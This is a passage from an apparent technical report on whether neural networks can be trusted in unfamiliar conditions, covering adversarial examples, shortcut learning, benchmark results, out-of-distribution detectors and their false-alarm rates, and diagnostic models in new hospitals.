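Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks compute. A single unit forms a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights w₁ to w_d. If an adversary moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Random movements of the same size mostly cancel, and the typical change is only ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²). With weights of equal size, the adversary's change is larger by a factor of √d, which is 32 for an image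 of 1,024 pixels and 100 for one of 10,000. The adversary's advantage therefore grows with the number of inputs, and networks are used because they can handle thousands of inputs.

How much this matters for safety, as opposed to security, is debatable. Lohn points out that snow does not change how it falls to fool a camera, and that nobody calls cars brittle because a vandal can drain the brake fluid. For an integrity level, inputs that the network gets wrong matter in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary traffic. Still, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network can misclassify an image almost identical to one it classifies correctly, and that random sampling near the image would probably not reveal the error. Error-free tests around a few chosen scenes are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

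Training a network to resist adversarial attacks can also make it worse at handling other changes to its inputs. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested five networks trained on adversarial examples. The stronger this training, the worse the networks coped with random damage to the images, and turning the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by half. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions: a version trained to resist attacks did worse than the ordinary one in most tests of natural variation.

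### Shortcuts

A network can pass every test on familiar data and still have learned the wrong thing. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

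At least three rules fit those training images: they could be sorted by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Images held back from the same source fit all three rules too, so testing on more of them cannot show which rule the network uses. To find out, the experimenters had to break the link between shape and position.

The same thing happens with photographs. Classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach because they have learned to associate cows with grass. One network captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Many classifiers rely on surface texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Medical networks have also learned to use marks on X-rays as shortcuts.

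Collecting more photographs does not necessarily help, because the link is often real (cows usually do stand on grass). Data that break the link do help, as with the zebra crossing. A network's design can also rule out particular shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used position to tell stars from moons, because it applies the same weights to every part of an image. But both remedies require someone to think of the shortcut first.

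### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that the shortcuts a network learns depend partly on chance as well as on the training data. A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. They also took a larger network, BiT, which had already trained on 300 million photographs, and repeated only the last stage of its training 30 times. They then tested all 80 networks on the most severely damaged photographs in Hendrycks and Dietterich's set, and on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

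| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had almost the same scores on clean photographs, but the scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on clean photographs barely predicted its score on damaged ones, and a copy that did well with one kind of damage did not reliably do well with another. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet photographs.

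D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with equally good scores on held-back data. The random seed, rather than the data, then determines which of these networks the developers get. They found the same pattern in networks that diagnose eye disease, whose accuracy varied with the seed on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

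In a safety case, stress tests on one trained network are therefore evidence about that network, not about the procedure that produced it. A retrained detector may behave differently in snow even if it gets the same score on the usual test set, so an assessor would need to see new snow test results.

### Predicting accuracy in new conditions

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much more regular pattern than these results suggest. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data. They stretched both scales near 0 and 100 per cent, so that a step from 98 to 99 covers more distance than one from 50 to 51. The points usually lay close to a straight line. R² measures the share of the variation that the line accounts for,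 and an R² of 1 means all of it.

| Training data | Changed test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, in the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras elsewhere, for networks first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras elsewhere, for networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

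Accuracy on changed data was almost always lower than on the original data, often by a wide margin, but it could be predicted from accuracy on the original data. Larger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind changed both accuracies but seldom made a model depart from this relationship.

There are serious exceptions, in which accuracy on familiar inputs does not predict accuracy on changed ones. One task was to find tumour tissue in microscope slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data and stained its slides differently. Among networks that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The relation also failed for some simulated damage, such as random noise. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved for a simple kind of classifier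 that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can lead to large errors on changed inputs. In experiments, models that scored better on ordinary inputs sometimes did worse on changed ones.

Miller and colleagues' lines are consistent with the results on seeds. Miller and colleagues fitted them to models whose ordinary accuracy differs widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose ordinary accuracy was the same. A line can fit 3,000 models well and still be no help in choosing which of 50 equally accurate ones to install.

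Developers also don't have a line in advance for a new condition such as snow. As with Ben-David and colleagues' bound, drawing one takes labelled images of snow, which would give the detector's accuracy directly. *Accuracy on the Line* is therefore mostly useful to researchers, because it shows that their progress on familiar data usually carries over. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a more practical method for developers. When accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other tend to lie on a similar one, and counting agreements requires no labels. Developers could then estimate accuracy in snow from unlabelled pictures of snow. But the method has the same exceptions, and it still needs pictures of the new condition.

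### Comparisons with people

In *Partial success*, Geirhos and colleagues showed 90 people in a laboratory and 52 networks images from 17 altered collections, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with various amounts of noise and blur. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Older networks did much worse than people, but the best networks equalled or beat them on most of the collections. The size of the training set made the most difference. Conventional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a newer design trained on one million.

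The experimenters showed people each image for only a fifth of a second to make the comparison fair, since the networks process an image in a single pass. The result shows that networks can match people under these conditions, which they could not do in 2018. But a driver who is unsure can look again, and the test used still pictures, whereas in a street people notice pedestrians largely by their movement.

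Equal accuracy did not mean equal errors. The researchers measured how far a person and a network were right and wrong on the same images, using

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each 95 per cent accurate will match on 90.5 per cent of images even if their errors are unrelated, so κ counts only what exceeds that. Networks and people had much less in common than people had with one another, while networks of quite different designs tended to fail on the same images. A human driver supervising a network may therefore be caught out by errors that no person would make, although a person's errors are at least a useful complement to the network's.

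Results for speech are similar. Lohn collected published error rates for Deep Speech 2, a 2015 transcription network, and for people transcribing the same recordings.

| Recordings | Network, words wrong | People, words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| British and other Commonwealth accents | 14.9% | 8.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |

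The network outperformed people on easy recordings but lost this advantage on harder ones. Its performance declined more steeply than theirs but did not collapse.

### Large pretrained networks

Since about 2021, developers have increasingly started from networks trained by others on very large, general datasets. CLIP and its successors learned from captioned images, in some cases billions of them, and vision-language models build on such networks to answer questions about pictures. BiT, in the table above, is an earlier example. Its broader training raised accuracy on pixelated photographs from 20 to 56 per cent, a far larger gain than on clean photographs, but its copies still differed in stress tests.

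Researchers disagree about where this robustness comes from. One explanation is that training data from the web already include sketches, snow and fog, so tests meant to be unfamiliar no longer are. On this view, wider data have enlarged what Hodge and colleagues call M, the region the network adequately represents, but the network is still as weak outside it. The finding that training-set size matters most fits this explanation. So does the premise of *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) that vision-language models fail on concepts absent from their training data. The paper proposes a remedy for these failures.

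The other explanation attributes more of the performance to the network's design. *CLIMP* (2026) describes a network that replaces CLIP's usual internal structure with one called Mamba. After training on about 12 million captioned images, it did better on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult in this respect, than a standard CLIP network trained on 167 times as many images. The paper calls this direct evidence that design can outweigh the amount of data. However, ImageNet-O is one of five test sets, and across all five the better of the two Mamba versions averaged only 35.2 per cent, two points above the best conventional design trained for comparison. The data explanation seems better supported at present, but the two are compatible, and a good design could well make better use of varied data.

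Nobody can list what a collection of two billion images contains, so an assessor cannot easily tell whether a test image is unfamiliar to the network. Good results on simulated fog might mean that the network copes with new conditions, or that it saw a lot of fog in training. Wide training has not removed the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may perform much worse on medical images, on charts, or under unusual lighting and viewpoints. It adds that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of questions, so it is hard to know whether a model would give the same answer if a question were reworded.

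Rare road scenes are especially hard to test because testers have so few pictures of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 independent pictures of people on crutches crossing in heavy rain are enough to estimate a detector's miss rate only to within 14 percentage points. Computer graphics can supply as many pictures as testers want, and Alcorn and colleagues showed that a network can recognise rendered vehicles as readily as real ones in ordinary views. But testers would still need the scarce real pictures to check whether the network responds to rendered rain as it would to real rain.

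### Environments that nobody has seen

The tests described so far change the appearance of things the network was trained on. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to the strong sense of "novel". The benchmark consists of small puzzle games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes in detail. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action. They get no instructions and have to discover by experiment how the game works and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, so a system scores better by working out the game than by trying everything.

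When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on games kept out of public view, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That test used the foundation's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. With a different harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

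OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher figure of 99.9 per cent and claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises how this figure spread, often beside the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's previous model scored in the Standard harness. Only Astra's 62.7 per cent is comparable with that score, because it came from the same harness. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard one. The software around an unchanged model accounted for the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, which is a reason for assessors to test the complete system.

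On either figure, the rise is the best laboratory evidence yet that a neural network can act well in situations unlike those it trained on. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* still described the latest reasoning models as having limited ability to cope with new domains, a judgement that quickly became outdated. Some doubt remains about how unfamiliar the games were. The same paper reports that another model, Gemini 3, used the correct colour code for an earlier ARC benchmark without being told it, which suggests that it had trained on similar puzzles. Developers can also generate millions of practice puzzles. The designers made the hidden games different from the published ones to guard against this, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra practised on.

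Even if the games were wholly new to the model, a high average score would not establish a low failure rate. The score measures efficiency, so 62.7 per cent does not mean that the model failed at 37.3 per cent of the games, and 99.9 per cent does not mean one failure in 1,000. Even one failure in 1,000 would be far more than any integrity level allows a detector. The designers also chose the games for variety, not in proportion to the situations a machine meets in service, so the average gives no estimate of how often a system would fail on a road. Finally, a system can learn the rules of the games by making mistakes, because the games pause until the player moves, a wrong move uses up only one action, and some games have an undo button. But an emergency braking system has to respond correctly to an unfamiliar scene the first time, within a second or so.

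## Tests of detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An emergency braking system may not need to interpret every new kind of scene if a monitor detects unfamiliar images, since the car could then slow down or hand control to the driver. Kurd and Kelly's criterion G4 required little more than this.

Christopher Bishop proposed such a monitor in *Novelty detection and neural network validation* (1994). He suggested estimating the density p(x) of the training inputs and distrusting the network's output wherever the density was low. His example was a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines. When an input consists of a few measured quantities, engineers can estimate the density by placing a small hump over each training example and adding up the humps. Images can have thousands of pixels, which leaves even the nearest training examples far away, so most detectors for images use quantities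 that a network computes from the image.

### How detectors score an input

Each detector reduces an input to one number and raises an alarm if the number is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest number is the classifier's confidence. Softmax converts the class scores to probabilities, and the detector takes the highest one, called the maximum softmax probability. If a pedestrian classifier gives "person" 55 per cent and "nobody" 45 per cent, the result is 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would raise an alarm. This method misses any unfamiliar image about which the network is confident, and ReLU networks are often confident about inputs far from their training data.

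Softmax uses only the differences between class scores. Scores of 10 and 2 therefore give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and −3. The energy score,

log(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …),

also reflects their overall size. It is about 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. Familiar images tend to produce large scores, so the detector treats a low value as a warning.

Other detectors use the network's features, the internal values from which it computes the class scores. Developers record the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around those averages. For a new image with features z, the detector computes

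min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

known as the Mahalanobis distance. With one feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the image and the nearest class average. A feature three units from the average gives 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if it is 3.

Modern density detectors use generative models, networks that learn to produce images like those in the training data. A related method uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues cite a safety case for a pedestrian braking component that uses this method, and note that reconstruction error is less accurate near the boundary of the familiar data.

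An ensemble detector compares several networks trained for the same task. Suppose that one network gives a 99 per cent chance of a person and another gives 1 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent, the same as if both had said 50 per cent, but only in the first case do they disagree. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, separates the two:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

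The detector raises an alarm when the disagreement is large. As Rocha and colleagues found, however, networks can also make the same error together.

### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. A stricter threshold flags more inputs, which raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

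AUROC makes it easy to compare detectors across all thresholds, but a detector in a car has to use one. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify the false positive rate they require at a stated true positive rate. They add that in a safety-critical system, keeping the number of missed unfamiliar inputs low can matter more than a high AUROC.

### Results near the training data and far from it

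Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "far" if they differ plainly from the training data and "near" if they resemble it. For an animal classifier, a picture of a house number is far, and a picture of a dog breed missing from the training data is near. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet with several collections of unfamiliar images. They set the thresholds so that 5 per cent of familiar images caused false alarms. On average, detectors that used the class scores, including maximum softmax probability and energy, missed more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

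Detectors of the same kind did worse on text. A language network trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another was 96 per cent accurate on familiar examples. At the same 5 per cent false alarm rate, the detectors missed over 95 per cent of the examples from one unfamiliar collection and over 92 per cent from another, compared with the 95 per cent that would be missed by raising alarms at random on 5 per cent of inputs.

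Li and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The task had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. A pedestrian detector might not learn the difference between a person and a shop-window dummy for the same reason.

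To find out how much a better detector could achieve with the same features, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. On a difficult collection of unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, its AUROC was still at least 0.05 below a perfect score, even with features from a very large network trained on images from the internet. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their classifier was linear and a nonlinear one might separate the two groups better. Practical detectors did worse than the linear classifier.

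Inputs far from the training data are generally easier to detect, and developers can guarantee detection of extreme ones. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes adding an "unfamiliar" class whose score grows with the square of the features, so that it eventually exceeds all the others. For near inputs, the method still relies on training with examples of unfamiliar images. But images that merely look very different from the training data can still go undetected. Li and colleagues found that pictures of striped textures, which show no objects, were no more likely than ordinary ImageNet photographs to produce uncertain predictions.

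In the best near result that Hodge and colleagues report, CLIP detected near images with over 90 per cent accuracy when given only the names of the unfamiliar classes. However, someone has to know those names beforehand, and CLIP may have seen such objects in training. Hodge and colleagues still list the gap between near and far detection as an open problem. Near inputs matter most for a detector on the road, because a person on crutches in the rain looks much like other pedestrians in the rain.

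### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

Developers normally have examples of familiar inputs only. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extended from a 2022 paper), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from these examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

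If every combination is possible, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases. Let R_in(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error rate on unfamiliar ones, and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Learning requires, for every α below 1,

min [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h),

where each minimum is over the available classifiers. In other words, one classifier must do as well on both kinds of input as the best specialist does on each.

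This fails when the two kinds overlap. Suppose the training data include distant people in fog, the unfamiliar inputs include distant statues in fog, and some of the images are indistinguishable. A classifier that accepts every image classifies all the people correctly, and one that rejects every image classifies all the statues correctly, so the right-hand side can be zero. The left-hand side must be greater than zero because no classifier can both accept and reject the same image. The best compromise depends on how common statues are, which can't be estimated from the training data because they contain no statues.

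Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for any family of classifiers that meets three conditions:

- Its VC dimension is finite.
- For every input, some classifier in the family rejects it.
- There is no limit to the number of inputs that a classifier in the family can accept.

Ordinary networks usually meet all three. Detection is difficult because a gap in the training sample has two possible explanations. If the sample contains no images of people on crutches, either the familiar distribution never produces them or the collectors happened to miss them. The sample is the same in both cases, but a detector should raise an alarm at such an image only in the first. For any sample size, some distribution spreads its images so thinly that the sample misses most of them.

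Fang and colleagues show that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a learner that must work for every possible distribution may still have to be trained on a large share of all the familiar images.

More useful positive results apply to restricted versions of the problem. With finitely many distributions of familiar inputs, detection is learnable if and only if each distribution has a single classifier that is close to the best both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work for images that clearly differ from the training data in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

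Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that such theory is far more pessimistic than experience warrants. The negative results apply when one learning rate must hold for all distributions. They find that several of these results become positive under non-uniform learning, where the number of examples needed can vary with the distribution. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice. But an assessor who does not know which distribution applies also does not know how many examples are enough. It is therefore much easier to support a claim that a monitor recognises snow, fog and a dirty lens than a claim that it recognises anything unfamiliar.

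### Uncertainty, density and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because existing detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its classes to choose. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so a network is rightly uncertain about them even though they are familiar. Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones and got an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats.

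As training data increase, the networks in an ensemble agree more closely, and they may agree about unfamiliar inputs too. A monitor based on disagreement could therefore become less effective as developers add training data. In an experiment with a single network whose final layer was uncertain, Li and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened as the amount of familiar training data grew.

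Density seems closer to what Bishop wanted, but it omits half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar).

A density detector estimates only the denominator, the density of familiar inputs. That is enough if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to be anywhere, but otherwise it can mislead. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring values by the true density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because values well below 0 also get high scores for unfamiliarity. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger values higher scores and achieves 0.92, the best possible.

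Li and colleagues found the same thing with real image features. As they made a density model fit the familiar features less well, it steadily got better at detecting unfamiliar images. A modern image generator also failed badly as a detector when they used its ordinary training error as the score.

An input with high density may not even be typical. If 1,024 independent values each follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the densest point has every value at 0. But nearly all samples lie about 32 units from that point, so an input exactly there would be very unusual.

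Newer density methods try to use more information. In *SCOPED*, Barkley and Culbertson (2025) use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns the direction in which the density rises fastest from any point. Their score combines the steepness of that rise with the density's curvature. They report that it nearly matches the accuracy of the best diffusion-based detectors with about a tenth as many runs of the model. Needing fewer runs makes the method more practical for a car, but it still contains no estimate of what unfamiliar inputs look like.

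Developers can supply that estimate by adding a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines than like cups. For road scenes, developers would have to collect unfamiliar examples that resemble those the car will encounter.

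Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give uncertain predictions for a collection of unfamiliar images. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10 per cent. Here the argument that a network can hand over unfamiliar inputs conflicts with the claim that it can generalise to them. For example, to recognise pedestrians in snow, a network has to ignore the same snow that a monitor may have to detect.

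### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should flag the network's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) is correct, and call the monitor's ideal task, detecting inputs outside this scope, out-of-model-scope detection.

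A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still be poor at detecting a classifier's errors. In one of their examples, a classifier of small photographs was 93.7 per cent accurate on ordinary test images, 80.4 per cent on images brightened by a factor of two, and 37.9 per cent at a factor of four. Suppose that a monitor treats the images brightened by a factor of two as unfamiliar and detects them perfectly, giving it an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity. It rejects every brightened image, although the classifier is right about four-fifths of them, and accepts every ordinary image, including the 6.3 per cent that the classifier gets wrong. With equal numbers of ordinary and brightened images, only about 20 per cent of the alarms coincide with an error, and the monitor misses about a quarter of all errors.

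Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 test scenarios, which covered new classes, changes such as blur, and adversarial attacks. They found that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by how well they detected such inputs did not identify the one that caught the most errors. They also got better monitors by fitting them only to training images that the network classified correctly.

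The case for judging monitors by the errors they catch is convincing, but a perfect monitor would be as hard to build as a perfect detector. If a monitor caught every case in which a pedestrian detector wrongly reported "nobody", engineers could reverse those answers and never miss a pedestrian. Measuring errors in new conditions also requires labelled images from those conditions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) offers a compromise. It starts from EASA guidance that distinguishes monitors of a network's input, its output and its internal description of the situation, and proposes a monitor of the third kind. Developers first identify the meaningful internal features on which the output depends. In a landing system, these might correspond to the edges of a runway. If those features are absent, the monitor discards the output,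 even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence score is high. The paper also calls this out-of-model-scope detection, but its monitor tests whether the output is based on the right features. Those features can be present when the output is wrong, so the monitor would not catch every error in Guérin and colleagues' sense.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar frames and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones. The probability that an alarm is right is

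(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2 per cent. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, of which 3.6 are unfamiliar on average. The table shows the result for this detector and three others. The second catches 40 per cent, slightly better than the average in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

| Unfamiliar frames caught | False positive rate | Correct alarms an hour | False alarms an hour | Share of alarms that are right |
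|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 1,800 | 0.08% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 3.4 | 36 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 49% |

In a car, the first detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds, even though it would do very well in a benchmark. Its AUROC would be 0.99 if its scores for familiar and unfamiliar frames followed two bell curves of equal width. A driver would soon ignore the alarms, and a car that slowed down for each one would hardly move. Hodge and colleagues also warn that too many false alarms make a system slow and lead operators to distrust it.

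The detector also misses 0.18 unfamiliar frames an hour. If the limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, no more than about one in 18,000 of those missed frames can lead to a dangerous failure. Many would be harmless, but the detection rate alone does not show how many.

Pooling several frames can reduce false alarms. Suppose that the monitor acts only if at least four of five consecutive frames set off the detector, and that errors in different frames are independent. The chance of a false alarm in a half-second group falls to

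5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003,

which is about one false alarm in four and a half hours. If an unfamiliar object is visible in all five frames, the monitor still catches it 98 per cent of the time.

But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent. If reflections on a wet road trigger the detector once, they will probably trigger it in the next four frames. If the errors were completely dependent, 5 per cent of the groups would still give a false alarm, or 360 an hour. Hodge and colleagues describe a method that combines predictions from a sliding window of frames using Fisher's statistical test, but the standard form of that test also assumes independence.

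Pooling also takes time. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in half a second, which is half its braking distance, and a child visible for only three frames between parked cars would not trigger the four-frame rule. Pooling over minutes or hours works well for slow changes, such as a lens gradually getting dirty, because the delay matters much less.

### When there is no safe state

Correctly detecting an unfamiliar input helps only if the system has something safer to do. Lohn accepts that detection is valuable in driver-assistance systems that can return control to a person, but this option disappears as automation increases. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to choose whether to swerve or keep its course, however unfamiliar the image is. Lohn gives similar examples from military systems that have lost contact with their operators and from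 cyber defence, where events may move too fast for anyone to intervene.

Stopping is safe for some vehicles in some places, but an emergency braking system may receive an unfamiliar image just when it must decide whether to brake. Braking could cause a rear-end collision, and not braking could kill a pedestrian. Lohn suggests that the system could rely more on other sensors, such as radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). That works only if those sensors do not fail in the same conditions, and it leaves the car dependent on fewer components. Lohn concludes that where the network is indispensable, assessors have to estimate how well it performs on unfamiliar inputs, which detection was meant to make unnecessary.

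Hodge and colleagues are more optimistic and regard detectors as a vital part of a safe autonomous system. However, they object to treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time can still allow serious hazards in the remaining 1 per cent. An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily unsafe. They describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should keep working under a black ceiling, yet many detectors would raise an alarm. An ideal detector would respond only to unfamiliar features that matter for the task, which requires someone to know which features those are.

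They also point out that more complex detectors tend to be slower, and that few papers report running times and even fewer report the longest time a detector might take. They consider common approximate ensemble methods inadequate for most safety-critical use during operation, and suitable only for verification before use or for systems with low integrity levels. Most research also examines how unfamiliar inputs affect the network without following that effect through to the vehicle. For an emergency brake, tests would have to cover the whole sequence from the unfamiliar image to the alarm, the fallback action and where the car stops.

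## Tests in medicine, weather forecasting and flight

Researchers in medicine, weather forecasting and flight have tested systems built for practical use in conditions absent from their training or design data. In these fields, researchers can eventually check how well a system performed, because doctors confirm or rule out a disease, forecasts can be compared with the actual weather, and an aircraft responds well or badly to its pilot.

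### Diagnostic models in a new hospital

Hospitals that install a diagnostic network usually haven't supplied any of the data used to train it. Their patients have the same diseases as patients elsewhere, but their X-ray machines may differ, and so may the proportion of people examined who are ill. Testing a network on patients from a place that contributed no training data is called external validation.

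Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from one or two of the sources, then tested them on held-back X-rays from the same sources and on X-rays from the other sources. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from the other sources. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

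The higher figure came partly from differences between the hospitals rather than from detecting disease. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH ones, and a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for any disease, gives an AUROC of 0.86. This shortcut worked on held-back images from the same two hospitals but didn't help with images from Indiana.

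Two years later, developers trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in X-rays, often with positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined which parts of the images influenced such networks and found that they relied on features unrelated to the illness. The networks appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals.

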